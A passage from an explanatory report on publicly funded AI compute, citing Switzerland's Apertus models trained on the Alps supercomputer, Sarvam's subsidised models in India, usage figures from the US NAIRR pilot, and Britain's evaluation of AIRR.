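Supporters reply that public machines do not need to match those of frontier developers to be useful. The best evidence is Apertus, a family of open models that Swiss universities trained on the public supercomputer Alps and released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The universities also published the training data and methods, which frontier developers rarely do. In India, Sarvam used its subsidised chips to develop models with 30 billion and 105 billion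 parameters, which it presented in February 2026.

There is less evidence about the wider effects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR's pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years, while NSF, the US science agency that runs it, counts more than 800 research projects. These figures show that researchers want the service, but they don't measure how much of the work could have been done without it. In November 2026, Britain published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. It covers the set-up and first phase of operation, so it can serve as a baseline for later results.
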